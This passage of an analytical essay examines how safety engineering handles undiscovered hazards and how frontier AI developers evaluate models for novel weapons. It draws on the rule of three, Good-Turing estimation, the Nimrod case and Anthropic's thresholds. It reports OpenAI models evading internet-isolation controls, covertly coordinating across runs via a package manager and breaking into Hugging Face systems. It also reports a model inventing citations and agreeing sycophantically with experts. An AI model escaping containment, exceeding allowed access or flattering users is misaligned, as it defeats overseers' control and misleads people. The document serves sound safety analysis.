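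Still, the operators did not need to know about the reaction to stop it. STPA expresses safety as limits on a system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A control system that cut the heating when the pressure rose too far would have helped, whatever caused the rise. The control system at Moerdijk did not do this, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hot spots. A limit like this is among the best defences against an unidentified hazard, but it works only if engineers can measure what it limits. Nobody can measure whether an AI model's answer would contribute to a weapon that no one has thought of.

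### Unknown scenarios on the road

Carmakers have a standard that deals explicitly with unidentified hazards. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot in Florida drove under a white trailer that was crossing the road against a bright sky. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the driver, Joshua Brown, died. No part had broken, but the system was not good enough for that situation.

The International Organization for Standardization's 2022 standard, ISO 21448, covers unidentified hazards. It divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them.

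| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Keep safe as the design changes | Discover some by testing |
| Unsafe | Redesign the system or restrict its use | Search for them, then estimate what remains |

Developers look for unknown unsafe scenarios by studying accident reports, simulating unusual combinations of weather and traffic, and driving long distances on public roads. When they find one, they can improve the car's sensors or stop the system from operating in those conditions. The standard does not require them to find every unsafe scenario, but they must argue that the remaining risk is below a target they set beforehand, and they must keep monitoring the cars after selling them.

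Most unknown scenarios in this sense are new combinations of familiar things, such as a white trailer against a bright sky. A long enough test drive would probably encounter many of them. But new things can also appear on the road after testing. Companies began renting out electric scooters on city streets in 2017, so a car that passed every test in 2016 would not have encountered a crowd of them. The standard relies on monitoring to catch such changes, which works best if the first encounters do little harm.

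### Recording the doubts that remain

A defeater is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes defeaters that challenge a claim from those that challenge the reasoning behind it. If a company claims that a failure is impossible, a record of that failure is direct evidence against the claim. If the company's evidence comes from a different version of the machine, the claim could still be true, but the evidence does not support it.

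Hawkins recommends looking for defeaters after each step of the argument, before building on it. His example is an insulin pump whose safety claim depends on a list of three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A reviewer could ask about patients who are allergic to the pump's adhesive, which the list does not cover. The developers would then have to add a fourth hazard or explain why they need not.

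Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021, makes defeaters a formal part of the safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* explains that it examines a case from a positive view, which contains the argument for safety, a negative view, which contains the defeaters, and a view of the remaining risk. The developers answer each defeater with further argument or evidence, or change the system so that the defeater no longer applies. If they can do neither, they record it as a residual doubt and judge whether the risk is small enough to accept.

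Assessors can record only the doubts they can state. An assessor of RSA in 1977 could have recorded the possibility of a fast factoring method, but not of a quantum computer. A general entry such as "somebody discovers something we have not thought of" would have been true, but it would have applied equally to every system and given the designers nothing to fix.

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. If every possible discovery counted as credible, no claim that depends on present science could meet this standard. Assessors therefore have to decide which discoveries are credible.

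*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* adds two practices to Assurance 2.0. Decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand, and they treat unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has yet put into words. The second practice is sensible because experts often sense that an argument is weak before they can explain why. But it still depends on somebody having a relevant suspicion, and many chemists in 1930 could have felt comfortable about CFCs.

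### Leveson's criticism and the loss of a Nimrod

Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. *NYTimes*, a post on a safety engineers' mailing list summarising the criticism, adds that reviewers have the same bias. It argues that detailed rules based on past accidents would work better than judging each argument separately.

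The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is a well-known example. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry found that this had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books).

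Haddon-Cave wrote that the Nimrod safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. His findings support Leveson's description of the bias better than they support abandoning safety cases.

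Other safety engineers are divided. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of Leveson's objections, such as the premise that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard confirmation bias as a credible problem. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of the bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a reply on the mailing list, disagrees, drawing on personal knowledge of companies that presented the same evidence about the same equipment under both kinds of regulation. It reports no systematic bias in how people assessed that evidence.

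Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a "bold statement". A higher accident rate offshore might come from the dangers of drilling at sea, so comparing industries is weak evidence about the effect of safety cases.

Hawkins counters the bias by requiring authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons why they might be wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Whichever method they use, companies need reviewers who will not suffer for finding a problem. Appointing an independent adviser may not be enough, since the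 Nimrod had one and still flew with the fault.

A search for defeaters could well have saved the Nimrod, since every engineer knew that fuel burns and that hot pipes can ignite it. The search would help much less with a danger that depends on unknown science, because it works by removing bias, which makes people more willing to notice what they could already have found.

### What 1,000 successful tests show

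An assessor can learn something about unidentified failures from tests, even without listing their causes. Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% level, the upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

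The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. A system that fails 0.3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 1,000 trials.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* describes a hypothetical AI agent that helps a charity with its donor records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The essay warns against concluding that the agent cannot leak. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.03%, so the test results are consistent with as many as 300 leaks if similar agents handle a million requests. Clymer similarly argues in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that some problems may be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment.

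The amount of testing required becomes very large when the acceptable failure rate is low. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

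### Why testing cannot support the lowest failure rates

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one computer, or about 34 years with 10,000.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that engineers could not measure software reliability at this level. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of the same program. Suppose that each of three versions fails in one hour out of every 1,000. If their failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only one time in a billion. But engineers cannot assume independence, and confirming it would take as much testing as measuring the reliability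 directly. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Leveson compared 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in another 1993 paper, using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

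t / (t + s).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To be even 50% confident that it will run for a billion hours without a failure, an assessor would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

An assessor who begins with good reasons to trust the system can justify a stronger claim, but those reasons must come from outside the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered several sources, including the quality of the development process, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They thought these could strengthen a claim but could not justify a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

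AI developers can run tests much faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once, but people also use a model far more often than an aircraft. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows less than a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe a year. If people ask the model a billion questions a year, the chance per question must stay below about 1 in 10¹⁶. By the rule of three, the developers would need 3 × 10¹⁶ tests without a catastrophe, which is as many questions as users would ask in 30 million years. Testing alone cannot justify the limit, even if the model never encounters anything new.

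### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

When tests do produce failures, their pattern contains information about what is still missing. Alan Turing devised a way to use it while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and his colleague Jack Good published it in 1953. Testers sort the failures into types and count how many types have appeared exactly once. If this number is f₁ after n tests, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test will show a new type is

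f₁ / n.

If 500 tests show 10 failure types exactly once, the estimate is 10/500, or 2%.

To see why, suppose that one of the 500 tests, chosen at random, had not happened yet. It would show a new type of failure only if that type appeared in none of the other 499 tests, which is true of exactly 10 of the 500. If the next test is like the earlier ones, it should show a new type of failure about equally often.

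The Good-Turing estimate gives a probability to something that nobody has described, but Good and Turing assumed that testers took repeated samples from one population. Scientists who propose theories are not sampling from a fixed population of theories, so the estimate does not contradict Salmon's view that the likelihood of a "catch-all" hypothesis is intractable.

The 2% estimate is rough because it is based on only 10 types seen once, and the true figure could easily be 1% or 4%. It also doesn't measure severity, since the next new failure might be a misspelt name or a death. If no type had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but rare types could still exist.

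### When the future differs from the tests

All these calculations assume that the same kinds of situation will arise in the same proportions as in the tests, and that the same outcomes will count as failures. A discovery can make these assumptions false even if the system does not change.

In a hypothetical example, the staff of a technical library answer 1,000 chemistry questions in 1938. Ten are about purifying uranium, which manufacturers then used to colour glass and pottery. A safety assessor reads all the answers, finds none that would help anyone build a powerful new weapon, and uses the rule of three to put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of such answers. By the summer of 1940, an assessor who had read Frisch and Peierls's memorandum might review the same 1,000 answers and count all ten about uranium as failures, a rate of 1%.

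People who had heard about fission would probably also ask about uranium more often. If uranium came up in 5% of questions, the failure rate would be 5%, almost 17 times the assessor's bound. The Good-Turing estimate would have been no more useful, because the assessor would have found no failures of any type in 1938 and the estimate would have been zero.

A larger sample would only have made the assessor more confident. With a million answers, the upper bound would have been 3 in a million, even though 10,000 of those answers would have been about uranium, which nobody knew was dangerous.

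Leveson deals with change by identifying the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold. At Moerdijk, this would have meant checking whether the composition of the catalyst had changed. But people can watch an assumption only if they know they are making it. In 1938, hardly anyone apart from a few readers of Ida Noddack's article would have thought to list as an assumption that uranium nuclei do not split.

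### Can AI developers use these methods?

Safety researchers disagree about how well these practices transfer to AI. Feakins and colleagues think many of them can transfer, and that safety cases for frontier AI have left out much of what made the method useful elsewhere. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to wait until a model is finished, look for dangerous behaviour, and argue that the model is safe because they found none.

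Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training, with choices such as which data to use, and to continue until the developer retires the model. They also want developers to keep a log of hazards and name a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. British regulators expect companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can stop when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

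Feakins and colleagues also question how AI developers decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is that large, and who should decide. A narrow definition could lead developers to ignore small incidents, which in other industries are often the first sign of a larger problem.

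The statistics support their complaint about relying on final tests. Starting earlier could also reduce some undiscovered hazards. If a developer removes detailed virology from the training data, for example, the model may become less useful for many biological weapons, including some that nobody has conceived of. But as with the Nimrod, the result depends on which hazards people list, and Feakins and colleagues' worked example covers only two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

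Long (2026), a doctoral student in the safety research group at the University of York, where Hawkins and Feakins also work, is less confident that the methods transfer. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long explains that the first step in a safety case is to draw a boundary between the system and its environment. If engineers draw it too tightly, they miss risks they are responsible for, and if they draw it too widely, they have to address risks they cannot control. Long argues that drawing this boundary for highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

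Even for a simple machine, a safety analysis can miss hazards if it draws the system's boundary too narrowly. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The device worked well, and an analysis of the car alone would have found nothing wrong. But when customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars.

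The boundary is much harder to draw for AI, as an incident at OpenAI shows. Autio (2026) recounts in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* that OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They used a software package manager as a message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent, and eventually broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Autio asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools, or the whole group communicating through the message board.

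The rule of three assumes independent trials, so 1,000 runs that share information could provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate ones. Developers can respond by widening the boundary of the system they assess, as Clymer and colleagues recommend when they define the whole deployed system first. But a boundary around everything a capable model might reach could include other companies' computers, which the developer does not control.

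Long also describes how engineers limit a safety claim to an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, this might be dry motorways in daylight. Engineers also usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate misuse. A general-purpose AI model is much harder to limit, because people can ask it about almost anything and some of them will try to misuse it. A developer could restrict a model to questions about insurance policies, which would make the old methods easier to apply, but the model would lose most of its usefulness.

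Even when a domain is narrow, somebody can usually check its conditions. For example, a self-driving car can detect heavy rain and hand control back to the driver. But a dangerous discovery does not change how an ordinary chemistry question looks, and the person asking may hear about the discovery before the developer does.

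## Do AI evaluations measure the ability to make dangerous discoveries?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and some of these tests concern weapons that do not exist yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate category of risk. It has published its test results along with its doubts about what they mean. A test normally compares a model's answer with one that the testers know or can check. Testers have no such answer for a discovery that hasn't been made, so they have to measure something else and argue that it is a close enough substitute.

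### Anthropic's threat model for novel weapons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. In the report's threat model, a moderately resourced group, such as a team backed by experts, makes and uses a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The AI would contribute roughly as much as a team of world-class experts, suggesting hypotheses and helping to improve designs.

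A team could develop a novel weapon by combining published methods, which would be an engineering problem, or it might need to make a scientific discovery first. Anthropic's category covers both cases, and its tests do not distinguish between them.

Anthropic thought a catastrophe of this kind was highly unlikely, because a group would have to try to develop the weapon in breach of international treaties, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. The company still made the threat a priority because the damage could be enormous, defences would be hard to build, and rare catastrophes give little early warning.

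In August 2026 Anthropic put rough numbers on the three steps. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in his newsletter, gives them as a 1–10% chance that a given group tries, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful group's weapon is released. Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

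0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 × 10⁻³.

For one group, the chance is therefore between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Ten such groups would produce the overall range that Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

Mowshowitz thinks even the top of this range may be too low. Anthropic itself cited credible evidence of secret weapons programmes, so some groups have probably taken the first step already. The second number is also hard to defend, because the chance of success depends on how much an AI model helps, which the capability evaluations are supposed to measure.

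In February, Anthropic admitted that the threat model was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations". It had not worked out in detail which kinds of help from an AI would matter most, so it offered its test results only as general indications of risk. The method that Clymer and colleagues describe starts from a list of attackers' strategies, but Anthropic had no detailed list on which to base its proxy tasks.

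### What the February tests could show

Anthropic listed seven kinds of evidence about novel biological weapons.

| Test | Claude's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.603 | People with PhDs scored 0.14 |
| BioMysteryBench (difficult data-analysis problems) | 0.615 | People scored 0.573 |
| Routine analysis of genetic data | 0.732 (Opus 4.5) | Experts scored 0.623 |
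| Six short computational biology tasks | Passed the lower threshold on six and the upper threshold on three | Thresholds set in advance |
| Planning trial on a known virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more counted as ruling out the danger |
| Trial on designing new biological workflows | Some results worried some experts, but none worried all of them | Expert opinion |
| Two days of expert red teaming | Useful, but not consistently original | Expert opinion |

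A proxy task can support the argument that a model is unable to complete a dangerous project only if the model fails the task. A model that passes may still be unable to complete the project, which will require more than the task tests. Claude beat the human comparison on the first three tests and did well on the fourth, so those results are no evidence of inability. The case for low risk therefore depended on the three exercises in which people worked with the model or judged its output.

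The creative biology questions came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, and are about engineering harmless organisms. Claude scored more than four times as high as people with PhDs. This shows that the model can combine known techniques in ways the question writers recognise as good answers, not that it is four times as inventive as a biologist. Anthropic called the test a weak signal because nobody had established what score would correspond to a dangerous ability.

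BioMysteryBench is closer to research, since the model has to work out from data what is happening. Anthropic included it because a model that can do this could speed up science in general. But the people who set each problem already knew there was something to find. By contrast, Fermi's group split uranium in 1934 without knowing that it had a mystery to solve. A model might do well on BioMysteryBench and still overlook an anomaly nobody has pointed out, or it might be better at noticing anomalies than at solving set problems.

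The test of routine analysis used workflows taken from published papers. A high score suggests that a model could speed up researchers' work, whatever the project, but it is weak evidence of whether the project would lead to a new discovery.

The planning trial produced the strongest reassuring numerical evidence. PhD-level experts using the model made about three times as many critical failures as Anthropic required to rule out the danger. However, they were planning the reconstruction of a known virus. That tests whether people can carry out a long technical project with the model's help, which is mostly engineering. A group with a new discovery would also need this ability, but the trial can't show whether the model would have helped the group make the discovery.

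Only the red teaming addressed originality directly. Specialists in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon ideas with Claude. They found that it summarised the literature well and brainstormed quickly, but did not reliably come up with "genuinely novel or creative biological insights". It also invented citations, agreed too readily with the experts, and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

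Anthropic's verdict was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It also said it had left some data out of the model's training to make the model less dangerous. Someone who stole the model's weights could plausibly undo this with further training, so part of the inability that the tests found may be reversible.

### One good idea in a thousand

A model does not have to be consistently original to make a dangerous discovery, because one good idea could be enough. Suppose that one in every 1,000 of its suggestions is both new and useful. If experts read 100 suggestions, the chance that they see no good ones is

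0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

If about one in 1,000 of a model's suggestions is good, evaluations would correctly show that the model is not consistently original. But someone who collected 100,000 suggestions would have about 100 good ones, mixed in with 99,900 useless ones.

A model that has a few good ideas among many bad ones is more dangerous when the good ones are easy to find. In mathematics, where AI systems have already made discoveries, a computer can check a proof, so a model can fail thousands of times without losing much time. A biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to test one idea. The red-teamers' finding that Claude judged ideas poorly is therefore more reassuring than their finding that it rarely had original ones. It would be less reassuring if ideas became easier to check, even if the model stayed the same. A more informative evaluation would estimate how often the model has a good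 idea and how much work it takes to recognise one.

Developers could test discovery more directly by training a model only on texts written before a known discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. For instance, they could ask a model that knows only the physics of early 1938 what happens when neutrons hit uranium. A correct answer would be impressive, but a wrong one would be little evidence of how the model would do on other questions. The developers would also have to keep every hint from later work out of the training data. Frontier models train on far more text than exists from before 1938, so the test model would probably be much weaker than the model they wanted to assess.

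### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's capability threshold for novel weapons changed during 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July, the test is instead whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which Anthropic calls "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team complete the whole project, from design to release, when, with only the best AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of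 perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

The new version requires more help from the model, but it counts weapons that could cause an event comparable to COVID-19, not only those that could do far worse. Anthropic may have adopted the new test before July. *Behold Mythos!*, a June report by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the launch of Claude Mythos 5, already describes Anthropic's judgement as being about whether the model can substitute for human expertise.

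The wording matters in the case of Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, although this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording of the February threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company similarly concluded in its August risk report that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant groups but did not meet the new threshold.

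Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends partly on whether its help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. But the verdict was "not crossed" in both February and August, so anyone who compared only the verdicts could easily miss how much Anthropic's view of its models had changed. Webull, an online broker, also relayed the familiar rating of low risk with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons when it summarised the August report for investors.

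Mowshowitz considers it reasonable to focus mainly on the scenario in which scarce expertise is no longer a barrier, but worries about looking only at that one. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold, especially when a model is about to cross it. The point of setting thresholds in advance was to stop companies from talking themselves out of precautions later. But he expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even when it is technically below the threshold. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, restricting access to a wide range of the model's biological research abilities.

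The July wording is arguably better than "significantly help", which is vague enough to include what a search engine does for an expert. The July wording specifies who receives the help, what they must achieve and what to compare the help with, so testers can design a trial around it.

However, it is poorly suited to undiscovered hazards because it compares the model with existing specialists. No specialist knows the mechanism of an undiscovered hazard, so a model could replace specialists without finding such a mechanism. A model could also make the crucial discovery but be unable to complete the rest of the project. Jinek and colleagues made gene drives practical in 2012 without building one or even discussing them. A model that made an equivalent contribution would fall well short of a threshold that requires completing the whole project, from design to release.

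A discovery could also undermine the threshold's premise that scarce expertise is "currently" the main barrier, by providing a simpler method that doesn't require it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, already dispute how much protection comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to write down. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and warn that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. The explosive was already known, so their example casts doubt on the barrier but doesn't show that AI can discover a way around it.

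### Can a model replace a world-leading specialist?

In September 2026, Anthropic applied the new threshold again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not cross it. Its reasons were that the model was weak at coming up with new ideas, had poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical matters, and made mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch.

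Experts rated the model's help with catastrophic scenarios on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare and crucial insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. Participants complained that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

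When only a handful of people give ratings, chance can greatly affect the result. If one qualified expert in ten would rate the model's insights a 4, perhaps because of an unusual speciality, the chance that a panel of ten includes no such expert is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chemists' disagreement also suggests that the result depends heavily on who takes part and how they use the model.

A separate exercise tested more directly whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two biologists specialized in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team's plans apart. The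 best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

Generalists using the model did nearly as well as people trained in the field, which on a narrow reading counts against Anthropic's conclusion. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the exercise had only five teams, and all of them used the model, so it can't show how much of the result was due to the model. The specialists were not among the few hundred best in the world, and they still noticed problems that the model had missed, such as a conflict between two lines of defence. The task was also a defined problem with a defined enemy, so participants could make a good plan without discovering a new mechanism.

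*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold, but argues that the decision depends too much on the subjective judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. It also finds that Anthropic may have given the model too little time and computing power on one automated test, which involved modelling and designing genetic sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), which would cost about $50. The review estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources.

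A failure is evidence of inability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. Anthropic could check this by raising the allowance and seeing whether the score improves. The reviewers also object that Anthropic did not disclose any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it gave outside testers access to study other risks.

Anthropic relied on safeguards as well as the tests, giving the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same biological protections as its predecessor. A filter that blocks a whole area of research can work against an unidentified hazard within that area, but it also blocks useful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. In February the company had doubted that blocking everything relevant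 to novel weapons would benefit society overall.

Filters also work only when they are switched on. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological filters for outside contractors helping to train its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but after discovering the problem, the company thought it more likely that it had similar gaps it did not know about.

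### Weapons and energy research

Anthropic has another threshold, for models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which could in principle cover dangerous discoveries in any field. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security. But versions 3.0 and 3.4 of its policy both limit the evaluations to AI research for now.

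Anthropic says AI research probably suits current models best and is easier to assess than other fields. Automating it could also speed up AI progress so much that all the other threats would develop quickly. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

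Doubling means achieving two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

Testing models on AI research makes sense as an early warning if they learn to automate that field first. But a model can excel in another field without being able to do AI research. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. A test of AI research would not have detected this ability, because AlphaFold 2 could not write code.

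Anthropic has looked at other fields less formally. For its August report, according to Mowshowitz, it considered robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, partly by interviewing people who work in them. One interviewee thought AI had sped up robotics research by about 10%, and in most of the other fields it was too early to see much effect. Such interviews can reveal a general change of pace, but they are much less likely to reveal a single dangerous result, which could come from a field where AI has barely changed the average pace of research.

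### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle novel threats

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates known from novel weapons in a similar way. A model reaches the "High" level if it can meaningfully help people with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. It also reaches "Critical" if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the full process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help.

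OpenAI's Critical level is somewhat better suited to dangerous discoveries than Anthropic's July threshold. It depends on whether an expert could develop something new with the model's help, so a model could reach it even if the expert did most of the work. But OpenAI faces the same difficulty in testing for it, because a fair test would require experts to try to invent an extremely dangerous weapon.

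OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the company from setting thresholds it could never check. It also excludes hazards whose mechanisms nobody has thought of yet, since nobody can measure progress towards something they can't describe. OpenAI puts some threats that don't yet meet its criteria, including nuclear and radiological ones, in a second group for further research, which helps with threats that people can name but don't know how to test.

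The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no separate level for novel weapons. A model reaches the framework's threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm, as judged in a set of reference scenarios. A new weapon would count as much as a known one if it led to the same harm. In practice, though, people have to think of the reference scenarios first. DeepMind generally studies the foreseeable routes to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to each.

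All three companies take novel weapons into account in some form, and they depend on people to imagine how a model might contribute to one. Anthropic defines most specifically who would receive the help, while OpenAI's threshold is the least restrictive about what those people might invent.

### What the law requires for unlisted risks

Companies also have legal duties, and European and Californian rules treat risks outside their lists quite differently. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

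Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and decide which are systemic. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and abilities without a fixed set of tasks. This could reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test for, although the testers would still have to recognise it as dangerous.

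The AI Act limits the duty by defining systemic risks in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. In 1977, a fast factoring method was a reasonably foreseeable threat to RSA, but an attack by quantum computer was not. Similarly, a developer would probably have to consider hazards that depend on a known open question, but could hardly be required to describe a mechanism nobody has thought of.

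California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk under the act must be foreseeable and must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

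A new biological weapon would fall within this definition, whatever science it used. But if a model helped somebody discover a non-nuclear explosive many times more powerful than TNT, the developer could argue that SB 53 did not require it to consider that possibility, because explosives are not normally classed as chemical weapons. Unlike the European code, SB 53 does not require developers to search for further categories. Developers can still go beyond the law. Anthropic, for example, uses a broader, plain-language meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its own policy and deals with the legal definitions in separate documents.

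### What a list of ruled-out threats leaves open

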